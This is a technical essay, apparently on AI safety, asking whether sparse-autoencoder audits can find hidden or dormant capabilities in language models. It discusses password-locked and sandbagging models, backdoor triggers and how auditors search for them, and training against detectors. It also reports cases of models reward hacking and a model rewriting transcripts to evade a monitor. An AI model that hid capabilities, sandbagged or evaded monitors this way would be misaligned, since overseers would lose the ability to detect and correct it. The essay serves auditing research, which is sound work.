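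The part a dictionary leaves unexplained can matter a great deal to an explanation of a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues, who explained behaviours with small networks of latents and kept the SAE errors as separate components. When Marks and colleagues removed these errors from the residual stream, the explanatory model broke down badly.

### What might be in it

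The simplest possibility is that the unexplained part contains features the SAE hasn't learned. Leask and colleagues identified latents in a large dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one. Adding them to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by about 10%, so it had missed at least some learnable structure.

Part of a feature missing from the dictionary can end up in another latent instead of the residual. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that if the missing feature "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the best "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction. If the two features are equally strong and one in a thousand passages about dogs involves a labrador, the latent would include about a thousandth of the "labrador" direction. The rest would remain in the residual, and the trace in the "dog" latent would be far too small for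 an auditor to notice.

The unexplained part may also include dense structure, which is spread over many dimensions on nearly every token and can't be rebuilt from a small set of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for dictionaries of orthogonal directions. If a component is spread evenly over n dimensions, K active latents recover at most a fraction of order K log n / n. With 50 active latents and 2,000 dimensions, that is about 19%, up to a constant factor.

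An experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On GPT-2 activations, error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.26, but on random Gaussian data of the same dimension the exponent was only about −0.04. A dictionary 1,000 times larger would reduce the first error by 83% and the second by 24%. Error from a dense component could therefore look irreducible at any practical dictionary size.

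Some of the error may reflect features that develop over several layers, since a standard SAE is trained on only one. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from SAEs on the earlier components that feed into it, and could predict at most about 10% of the total. This doesn't rule out features spread across layers, because an SAE can reconstruct one layer well without showing how its contents were built up.

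An SAE can fit badly even when its dictionary contains the right direction. In a synthetic test by Bal, 22 features each had a latent whose direction matched the feature's with a cosine above 0.9. Two of those latents never activated when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded dictionary up to 17 failed to activate. Better encoding would help in such cases, but poor encoding probably isn't the main problem. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear error barely changed.

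### Curved features and the shapes SAEs assume

A model's representations of the days of the week can lie on a circle, while SAEs reconstruct activations by adding fixed directions. If a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and only one of n evenly spaced latents can be active at a time, the average squared error is about π²/(3n²). Ten latents leave about 3% of the squared length unexplained, and 100 leave about 0.03%. If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reproduce every point exactly, with two for each axis of the plane.

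*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls these cases shattering, where many latents each cover a small spot, and compact capture, where a few shared latents span the whole shape. Dilution falls in between, with a moderate number of latents covering overlapping regions. In a synthetic test with 512 latents, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that compact capture was most common when about four latents were active, and less common with fewer or more.

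Goodfire's researchers found dilution in real models. One latent responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and both covered parts of a single temperature curve. Each label was correct, but neither described the curve. The researchers recovered such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping latents by how they activate together. An auditor could do the same, but only for features active often enough to give useful statistics.

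Curved features can also crowd out rare ones. If the circular feature is active on one token in 1,000, the nth latent on the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.0066/n³. A latent for an ordinary feature that appears once in ten million tokens lowers it by 10⁻⁷. The SAE would therefore put about 40 latents on the circle before giving one to the rare feature.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for effects of curvature in 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma models. Larger dictionaries helped less at layers where the activations were more curved. Curvature varies with other properties in real models, so they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, where they could vary it separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest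 size, with almost none remaining for flat shapes. It is less certain whether curvature in real models causes error that no dictionary size would remove, because only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate this.

The type of SAE matters too. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, show that each design assumes something about the shape of concepts:

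- **ReLU and JumpReLU** latents are active on one side of a flat boundary. They do badly on a concept that no flat boundary separates from the others, such as a cluster surrounded by other clusters.
- **TopK** latents compete, so each covers a wedge of directions. If a concept needs more dimensions than the fixed number of active latents, the reconstruction is poor.

Their own design, SpaDE, measures distances from learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It did better on synthetic clusters, a small language model trained on formal languages, and an image model. None of these tests involved a hidden capability, but the results give auditors a reason to train more than one type of SAE.

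### Do activations show which directions the model uses?

Some interpretability researchers argue that better dictionaries won't solve the problem, because activations reflect the data as well as the model. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers in each pair as unrelated. An SAE trained on its activations would learn pieces of the curve, although nothing in the model depends on it.

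A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss a direction that the model uses in a computation. For example, ten neurons might together approximate x², with the next layer using only one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum defines one direction in a ten-dimensional space. This direction need not stand out in the activations, so an SAE would probably miss it and return a handful of others.

Sparsity can also lead an SAE to learn combinations, such as "pet plus cat" instead of "pet" and "cat", or "red square" when the model represents colour and shape separately. The activations are the same whether later layers use the combinations or the separate properties.

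One reply is that auditors can change a direction and see whether the output changes. This would show that the curve is unused, but a direction that only overlaps with the one the model uses would also pass the test. Another reply is that "red square" is still useful to an auditor even if the model handles red and square separately. That seems right for finding out what a model represents, but it's less helpful for judging whether a list is complete, because a complete list of combinations can be enormous.

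Both sides agree that information from later layers helps. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations always points along the direction the next layer reads, so a few gradients reveal that direction. End-to-end SAEs use information from later layers during training, and some methods start from the weights instead. The results so far are mixed. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along directions from end-to-end SAEs, the outputs changed no more than with directions from ordinary SAEs.

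### What happens when activations move in random directions?

If a model ignored nearly every direction outside the dictionary, it would have much less room to hide a capability than the packing counts suggest. Researchers have tested this by pushing activations in different directions and measuring the effect.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early-layer activations from 30 short pieces of text towards a chosen direction, and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain angle. The researchers obtained directions for concepts such as gender by comparing sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Rotating towards these directions generally had more effect than rotating towards random ones.

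Their main test compared single directions with mixtures of two. If a model responds only to the overall size of a push, adjusted for how sensitive it is to each direction, a mixture should work as well as either direction alone. They summarise the result with an exponent p, which is 2 in that case and higher if single directions work better than mixtures. When the model is equally sensitive to both directions, a push along an even mixture has to be about 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along either one alone to have the same effect.

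The average exponent was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents, so mixtures had to go about 6% and 4% further, respectively. For random directions and other controls, the exponent was between 2.03 and 2.05, so mixtures had to go less than 1% further. The result for concepts held in six models. The true preference may be stronger, because in a toy model with known features, the exponent fell from above 3 to about 2.5 when the tested directions had a cosine of only 0.8 with the true feature directions.

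Models respond more to some directions than to others, but they don't ignore the rest. Across all the directions tested, those with the most effect had up to about 70 times as much as those with the least, on one measure of the change in output. In GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE directions always had more effect than purely random ones. Compared with random directions that vary like real activations, directions from some SAEs had more effect and those from others had less. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model responded more to movement towards artificial activations built from latents than to movement towards random points from a similar distribution.

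Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the small response to small pushes as error correction, which a model needs if it computes with overlapping features, but they acknowledge that it could also be general robustness or a tendency to return unusual activations to the normal range. Directions with a high exponent aren't necessarily features. In preliminary experiments, searching for the highest exponents produced directions that didn't behave like features.

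These tests can't show how many directions a model uses. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular feature, so random sampling would almost never come close to a hidden feature. A weak average response is compatible with either a few thousand important directions or a few hundred million.

A direction can still be useful even if the model responds weakly to it on ordinary text. Later layers might respond to it only when a password feature is also active, and the 30 pieces of text almost certainly didn't contain a password. Pushing along that direction would then do little even if the auditor had guessed it exactly. The experiments do make it less likely that a capability that works on ordinary inputs could use an arbitrary direction, since some later weights must respond to that direction specifically, and this takes parameters, which were already the tighter limit.

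### What the size of the residual says about a hidden capability

A residual of 20% or 30% is normal, and much of it probably consists of common features, curves and dense structure, so its size alone is no reason to suspect a hidden capability. But with a residual that large, an auditor can't claim to have explained the model's ordinary behaviour, because later layers use the residual too.

A small residual is only slightly more reassuring. Suppose 20 features of strength 1 are active on a typical token, along nearly orthogonal directions. A feature of the same strength that appears once in a billion tokens accounts for only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the average squared length of the activations. An SAE that reproduced 99.9% of that average, far better than any in the table, could still miss 20 million such features completely.

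Individual tokens would be more informative than the average. If the SAE normally leaves 20% unexplained, the squared error is 4 on a typical token and 5 on the one token where the rare feature is active. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in error size from the activation, so an auditor could look for tokens with much larger errors than predicted. The increase from 4 to 5 would probably be lost among ordinary variation, but a feature of strength 5 would raise the squared error to 29. This check can only work on text that activates the feature, because the feature adds nothing to the residual on other text.

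## Can a capability stay inactive for the whole audit?

A dormant feature has strength zero in every activation the auditors record, so its direction adds nothing to those activations. An audit can therefore cover every direction and still miss the feature because it covers too few inputs.

Suppose two models share all their weights except those of one neuron, which performs a necessary step of a dangerous skill. The neuron computes ReLU(u·h + b), and u·h + b stays below zero on every input in the audit. Its output is then exactly zero, so the two models produce identical residual streams and answers. Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so a dormant neuron in a real model usually still produces a small output. But a small output along an unknown direction would be very hard to recognise.

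It is also normal for most of what a model has learned to be inactive on any given text. For example, a model that has learned the melting point of an obscure compound does not use that fact while summarising a novel.

### How rare can a feature be and still go unseen?

Suppose auditors have a perfect detector for one feature and run it on n tokens drawn independently from some body of text. They never see the feature. An upper limit on its frequency p follows in three steps:

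1. The chance that a single token does not activate the feature is 1 − p, so the chance that none of the n tokens does is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very nearly exp(−pn).
2. This chance equals 5% when pn is 3.0, or p = 3/n.
3. If the feature were more common than 3/n, the auditors would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing it. So 3/n is the 95% upper limit.

Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For a corpus of that size, the limit is 3/500,000,000, or six in a billion. A feature active on one token in a billion never appears with probability exp(−0.5), or 0.61. It appears exactly once with probability 0.30 and more than once with probability 0.09. The auditors would need three billion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it.

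These figures are optimistic, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The SAEs process the corpus in passages of 512 tokens, about 977,000 in all. If a feature can be active only in passages on a certain subject, the passages are the independent samples, and the limit is about three passages in a million.

A low frequency can still mean regular use. If a service processed a trillion tokens a day, a feature active on six tokens in a billion would be active 6,000 times a day.

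### Estimating everything that has not appeared

The 3/n rule applies to one feature that auditors can name and detect. To find out how much they have missed in total, they could try the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It estimates the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from a sample:

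missing mass ≈ number of items seen exactly once / n.

An item with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The item's expected contribution to the missing mass is its probability times the chance that it never appears, or p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost the same. The sums over all items are therefore also close, so the number of items seen exactly once, divided by n, estimates the missing mass without requiring the individual probabilities.

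A token can activate several features, so the original setting, with one item per sample, doesn't quite fit. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives guarantees for the same formula when each sample shows several features. The formula then estimates the expected number of new features on the next token.

Suppose a model has 165,000 features that are each active on one token in a billion, and all its other features are common. In 500 million tokens, about 100,000 of the rare features never appear and about 50,000 appear once. The formula estimates the rate of new features as 50,000/500,000,000, or one per 10,000 tokens. The true rate is 100,000 features times one in a billion, which is also one per 10,000 tokens.

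The estimate has a margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error, in the one-item setting, between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 500 million samples, that is a typical error of about 35 in a million, or about a third of the estimate in the example. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution, however large the sample. Most known results also cover only the total missing mass, so they give no limit for any particular unseen feature.

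A more serious obstacle is that the formula requires auditors to recognise a feature they have seen only once. An SAE can't learn a latent from one example, because about 122,000 other batches would push the latent elsewhere. Examining the token by hand would not help much either. Its activation also contains all the other active features and the SAE's ordinary error, and auditors can't tell from one example which part belongs to the new feature.

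A trained dictionary therefore consists almost entirely of latents that were active many times. Auditors would find very few latents that were active exactly once, so the formula would return a missing mass close to zero even if the model had a million unseen features. The formula is more useful for things that auditors can recognise at first sight, such as the distinct subjects in their test prompts. It can then be used to estimate how much variety the prompts lack compared with their source.

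### The limits hold only for the text sampled

Both calculations assume that the model will later receive the same kind of text as in the audit. If the inputs that activate a feature are w times as common among the model's users as in the audit, the upper limit for those users is w × 3/n. With w = 1,000, the limit rises from six in a billion to six in a million. Auditors usually don't know w, and if the activating input never occurs in the audit's source of text, no value of w is large enough.

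A password is an extreme case. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible nine-token strings, so another billion tokens of web text would barely raise the chance of including the right one. Someone who knows the string can use it every time. The feature's frequency in web text is irrelevant because that person chose the string so that nobody else would type it.

Sampling heavily from a suspected subject, such as virology or network intrusion, helps here as it does in training an SAE, because it can make w less than 1.

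### Drawing out a skill with brief fine-tuning

Auditors can also alter the model. If it uses a skill only under some condition, a little training on correct examples may remove that condition, even if the auditors don't know the condition or the relevant directions. Researchers call this elicitation.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to measure how well elicitation works. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could see what a model was capable of by using the password, then calculate how much of that performance an elicitation method recovered without the password.

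For coding and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one locked area usually unlocked others too, even when each area had its own password. Demonstrations from an area that wasn't locked were much less effective.

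When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that weaker model but often remained far below their full ability. This partial recovery could matter a great deal if a model had a skill that no available expert could demonstrate.

If auditors can recognise a good answer but not write one, they can try reinforcement learning. In the 2024 experiments this usually worked, but it failed when the locked model's answers were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning failed to draw out strongly suppressed skills, while supervised training on good examples did so in roughly 10 to 100 steps.

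Later tests of supervised fine-tuning mostly support the 2024 results. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested two locked models with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task was enough to recover all the suppressed performance on it.

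But one of those two models withheld its ability only on a set of computer-security challenges, and training it on other tasks did not reveal this. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not reveal the hidden ability in either one. Taylor and colleagues also found that a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a modest improvement is weak evidence of a hidden skill.

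Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found a direct exception in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They fine-tuned two locked versions of Mistral, an open model, and reached an accuracy of only 18% to 39%. Writing the first words of the answer for the model gave 50% to 57%. The fine-tuning demonstrations may partly explain this, because they came from a pool of 400 MMLU questions, and the 2024 study had already found that multiple-choice examples are an inefficient way to unlock a model.

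Fine-tuning thus spares auditors from guessing a trigger, but they still have to suspect a specific capability before they will write demonstrations of it.

### Disturbing the weights or activations

Adding random noise to the weights requires no demonstrations. The hope is that the mechanism holding the skill back is more fragile than the skill, so the right amount of noise will break only the mechanism. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), noise raised the accuracy of a password-locked Mistral model with all five random seeds, but it did not help when the prompt contained the password.

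Noise did much worse in later tests. It recovered at most 3% of the gap in the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the best accuracy under noise averaged 1.09 times normal accuracy on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 times on tasks where they were not. The results varied too much for auditors to tell the two kinds of task apart reliably.

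Le and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They took the direction v along which locked and unlocked activations differ most on average, and replaced the activation's component along it with the value t that it has when the model answers honestly:

h → h − (h·v)v + t·v.

In one small model, the component along v was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. A push that stopped short of this threshold would have had almost no effect. In this model's 1,536 dimensions, a random push also has to be about 39 times as long as a push along v to move the component equally far. Noise in the weights probably fails for a similar reason, though it is not the same as a random push on the activations.

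Setting the component directly at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in all eleven models. Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest answers were enough to find the direction. The topic of the questions also mattered little, since a direction found with grade-school science questions unlocked hazardous biology knowledge.

However, the method needs some honest answers to copy, and an auditor has none if the skill is fully dormant. When Le and colleagues found their reference values without using the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on the dangerous knowledge. Directions also failed to transfer between models prompted to underperform and models trained to underperform.

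Niyigaba and colleagues used a method that does not need the password. They measured how closely the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, varied together when the model answered honestly and when it underperformed. They then trained small adjustments to the heads whose links to other heads had weakened most. The table shows accuracy for two kinds of altered model, each made once from Mistral's base version and once from its instruction-trained version. The "reinforced" models had received extra training to resist elicitation.

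| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Reinforced, base | Reinforced, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

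No method is best in every column, so an auditor has good reason to try several. Le and colleagues did worse on their own reinforced model than this table suggests is possible. None of the methods they tested, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the password still unlocked the skill.

They also found that scores can mislead. On a reinforced model released by other researchers, setting the activation component seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they also required coherent text, the figure fell to 35%.

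### Searching for the input that triggers it

Auditors can also search for the trigger. Trying strings at random is hopeless, but a search often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests in which other words also set off the planted behaviour and in which the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

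Some search methods use what a model has memorised from its training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that tries to make a model repeat training examples, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. It identified 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for unseen features. The scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, and it depends on the model having memorised the examples that planted the behaviour.

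Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid that dependence with a different approach:

1. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.
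3. They run both models on 518 groups of ten new prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ.

One of their suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter differed by 6.1 standard deviations more than the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise differed by 2.7 more. Neither group contained the trigger. The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight models with planted triggers. It scored 0.40 to 0.85, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.16 to 0.31.

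This greatly eases the sampling problem for triggers that have a meaning. If one token in a million came from text about Harry Potter, a corpus of 500 million tokens would contain about 500 such tokens, even if the exact trigger never appeared. The method gives little help in finding an arbitrary string, because the string has no related subject. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. They warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing is there.

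### Can the whole capability be dormant?

A triggered behaviour needs a way to detect the trigger, a way to pass that information on, and the skill that produces the response. Any of these might be inactive while the others are used regularly.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a harmless trigger that makes them continue an English text in French or German. SAEs trained on these models had separate latents for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal along the residual stream, and tracking the language afterwards. Latents that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain residual-stream latents could suppress the language switch, and adding some of them produced French or German without any trigger.

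*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a similar trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase, through an 8-billion-parameter model. Language probes still classified the text as English well into the later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The signal travelled separately from the model's ordinary language features, so an auditor watching those features would have had little warning even with the trigger present.

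The final output in both studies was ordinary French or German, which the models used all the time, so these experiments could not have revealed a skill that was dormant at every step, from reading the request to writing the answer. Such a skill would need its own parameters for all of those steps, and training is unlikely to build that duplicate when it can reuse what the model already has. But specialised knowledge, such as a recipe or a list of codes, may have no everyday use, and it could stay dormant throughout the audit while the model's general ability to read and write was active.

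Shared parts don't necessarily make a capability easier to notice, since auditors expect any capable model to have features for programming or chemistry. The mechanism that suppresses a skill may be easier to notice. In a password-locked model, that mechanism has to work whenever the password is absent, which is nearly the whole audit. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested underperformed on multiple-choice questions unless given a password. Even without the password, ordinary multiple-choice questions differed by 12.7 standard deviations more than the average group.

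Sharing may also explain why fine-tuning works so well on locked models. Training changes a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a neuron's ReLU outputs zero on every demonstration, a small change to its weights has no effect, so training doesn't change them, even if switching the neuron on would help. One demonstration can therefore unlock a skill only if most of that skill is already active or close to it. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden capabilities may depend on context in much more complicated ways than their locks do. Fine-tuning's high success rates come from password-locked skills and may not extend to knowledge that the demonstrations never activate.

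## Would training move a capability out of the auditors' sight?

Although a model has room to hide a capability, training would favour hiding it only if something rewarded the model for keeping it away from the auditors' tools. Ordinary training contains no such reward, but feedback from audits can introduce one. A model might also try to evade its auditors on its own initiative.

### Ordinary training ignores the auditors' dictionary

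*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two features lower a model's error equally well, training does not favor either one. This is true even if only one of them would match a latent in the auditors' dictionary. Auditors also usually train their SAE after the model is finished, so the gaps in its dictionary don't exist yet when the model learns its features.

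The dictionary, on the other hand, adapts to the model. If training had put a common feature along a different direction, an SAE trained on the model's activations would probably have learned that direction instead, because the pull p × s² doesn't depend on the feature's direction. So if nothing pushes the model to hide a capability, the most likely reason for it to be missing from the dictionary is that it is rare, which also keeps its interference with other features low.

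Training is also likely to build rare skills out of common features. Suppose a skill needs ten features and comes up on one token in ten million. If nine of the ten also serve other tasks and are active on one token in 1,000, the other tasks provide about 10,000 times as many examples of those nine as the skill does. The model will probably have learned them already, so training only has to add the tenth feature and connect it to the rest. The model would have to learn a separate copy of all ten from the rare examples alone.

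Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) gives an example of such reuse. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task's designer wanted, for example by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire's researchers used simple artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, then searched web text for the passages with the largest component along it. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. The models evidently represented cheating on code with a much more general concept of gaming a measure.

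This is encouraging for auditors, since a dictionary is likely to include such a general concept. But Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, so the example doesn't show that a rare capability would be as easy to find.

### When failed models are thrown away

The situation changes once audit results influence which model a developer releases. Suppose that 10% of candidate models have a dangerous hidden capability, which we can call a fault. The audit fails 90% of faulty candidates, but also 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

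- 100 are faulty, and 10 of these pass;
- 900 are clean, and 810 of these pass.

A candidate that passes is therefore faulty with probability 10/820, or 1.2%. If the developer discards each candidate that fails and trains another whose chance of a fault is independent of the last, the probability stays at 1.2% however many attempts it takes. Selection here cuts the risk from 10% to 1.2%.

Candidates from the same developer are rarely independent, though. They may learn from the same data, and if an attacker has tampered with it, every candidate could have the same fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all candidates are faulty and a 90% chance that none are, while the audit's errors remain independent across candidates. A faulty candidate is nine times as likely to fail the audit as a clean one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a fault by nine and each pass divides them by nine.

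| First candidate to pass | Chance it is faulty, independent faults | Chance it is faulty, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2nd | 1.2% | 10% |
| 3rd | 1.2% | 50% |
| 4th | 1.2% | 90% |

If the fault is shared across training runs, a developer who keeps retraining will always get a model that passes eventually, but by the fourth attempt that model is very probably faulty. The earlier failures are evidence about the training process, and a developer who reports only the final pass omits that evidence.

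The audit's errors may not be independent either. If a dictionary lacks a feature because the feature is rare, it will probably lack that feature in every candidate, so a shared fault of this kind would pass the audit on the first attempt. Repeating the same audit wouldn't help. If a model also passed a second detector with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, the chance that it has a fault would fall from 1.2% to about 0.14%.

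### When the developer trains on the detector

A developer could instead penalise the model during training whenever the detector finds something. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares this with discarding models that fail the test. In its example, 90% of training methods produce a misaligned model, and the test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. If the developer tries methods at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, by the same calculation as above. If the developer trains on the test, the essay estimates the chance at only about 10%, the same as with no test.

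The low estimate depends on the assumption that a small change to the weights can make any misaligned model pass while it remains misaligned. Training would then be likely to make that small change without fixing the misalignment. The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will probably turn one up, but advertising the sentence in advance may attract someone who has looked up the translation.

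Only experiments can show how well this assumption holds for real models and detectors. Experiments have shown that training against an internal monitor can weaken that monitor, although Fel and colleagues found that newly fitted linear probes could still detect the concept in most of their settings. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen report a similar result in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). After they trained models to be less harmful or more honest, a fresh probe could detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as a probe could before the training. They see this as evidence against a blanket ban on using internal signals in training.

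These results are less reassuring for an audit that looks for unknown capabilities. If training had changed such a capability so that an old detector no longer caught it, auditors wouldn't know which examples to collect to train a new probe.

Most development falls between discarding models and training on a detector. After a failed audit, a developer usually changes the data or the reward and tries again, and can aim each change at what the auditors found. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation can lead to overfitting even if the developer never trains on it directly. The risk is higher when the developer can make many different kinds of change.

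Anthropic also measured how much repeated feedback helps a model evade a monitor that reads training transcripts rather than activations. Its staff asked the model to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. With a single attempt, detection rates fell, but the monitor still rated every tested hack as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard on the monitor because it doesn't train against the monitor. It later clarified that the test covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

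### What developers keep out of training

The best-known statement of the strict position is *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect a model's misbehavior, because doing so teaches the model to defeat that signal.

According to the April 2026 update, Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos Preview against monitors that read activations or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering), with two exceptions. Filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of the training data taken from earlier models. A technical error also gave the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's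 ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

Both exceptions involve written reasoning, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic trained against its activation monitors. They do show how easily a developer can train against a monitor by mistake. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists further incidents, including a separate error during the training of Opus 4.6.

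OpenAI has also accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research concludes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge effect but not serious damage to monitoring. The grader could have responded to the reasoning too weakly for OpenAI's methods to detect but strongly enough to change what the model learned to write.

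Even a developer that makes no such mistakes will want to fix the problems its monitors find. Anthropic tries to limit the resulting feedback by keeping three things separate:

1. Its outer layer of oversight, which includes audits and the monitoring of training and deployment, serves as a test set. Anthropic doesn't train on it or repeatedly adjust fixes against it.
2. When this layer reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem, and use that to compare possible fixes.
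3. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither.

For subtler problems, Anthropic also tries to find the cause before changing anything. When one of its models was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, staff traced this to an imbalance in other training data. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety-research requests. Goodfire similarly proposes using its probes to find faulty training tasks that encourage reward hacking, so that the tasks can be repaired. Such a repair removes the cause of the behaviour, whereas penalising the probe's score during training may only stop the probe from detecting it.

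Separating the auditors' tools from training reduces selection pressure but can't remove it. If auditors reject a model and the developer keeps revising the training process until they accept one, their tools have influenced the result. This is a reason to hold some detectors back and use them only once, on the model that has passed every other test. A detector that played no part in earlier decisions keeps its original error rates better than one that has already filtered every candidate.

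The drawback of holding a detector in reserve is that it does nothing to improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on validation, argues that training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. It also argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines what it can still measure afterwards. The case for a reserve seems strong for hidden capabilities, because auditors have so few other ways to discover that a detector has stopped working.

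### Could a model hide a capability by its own effort?

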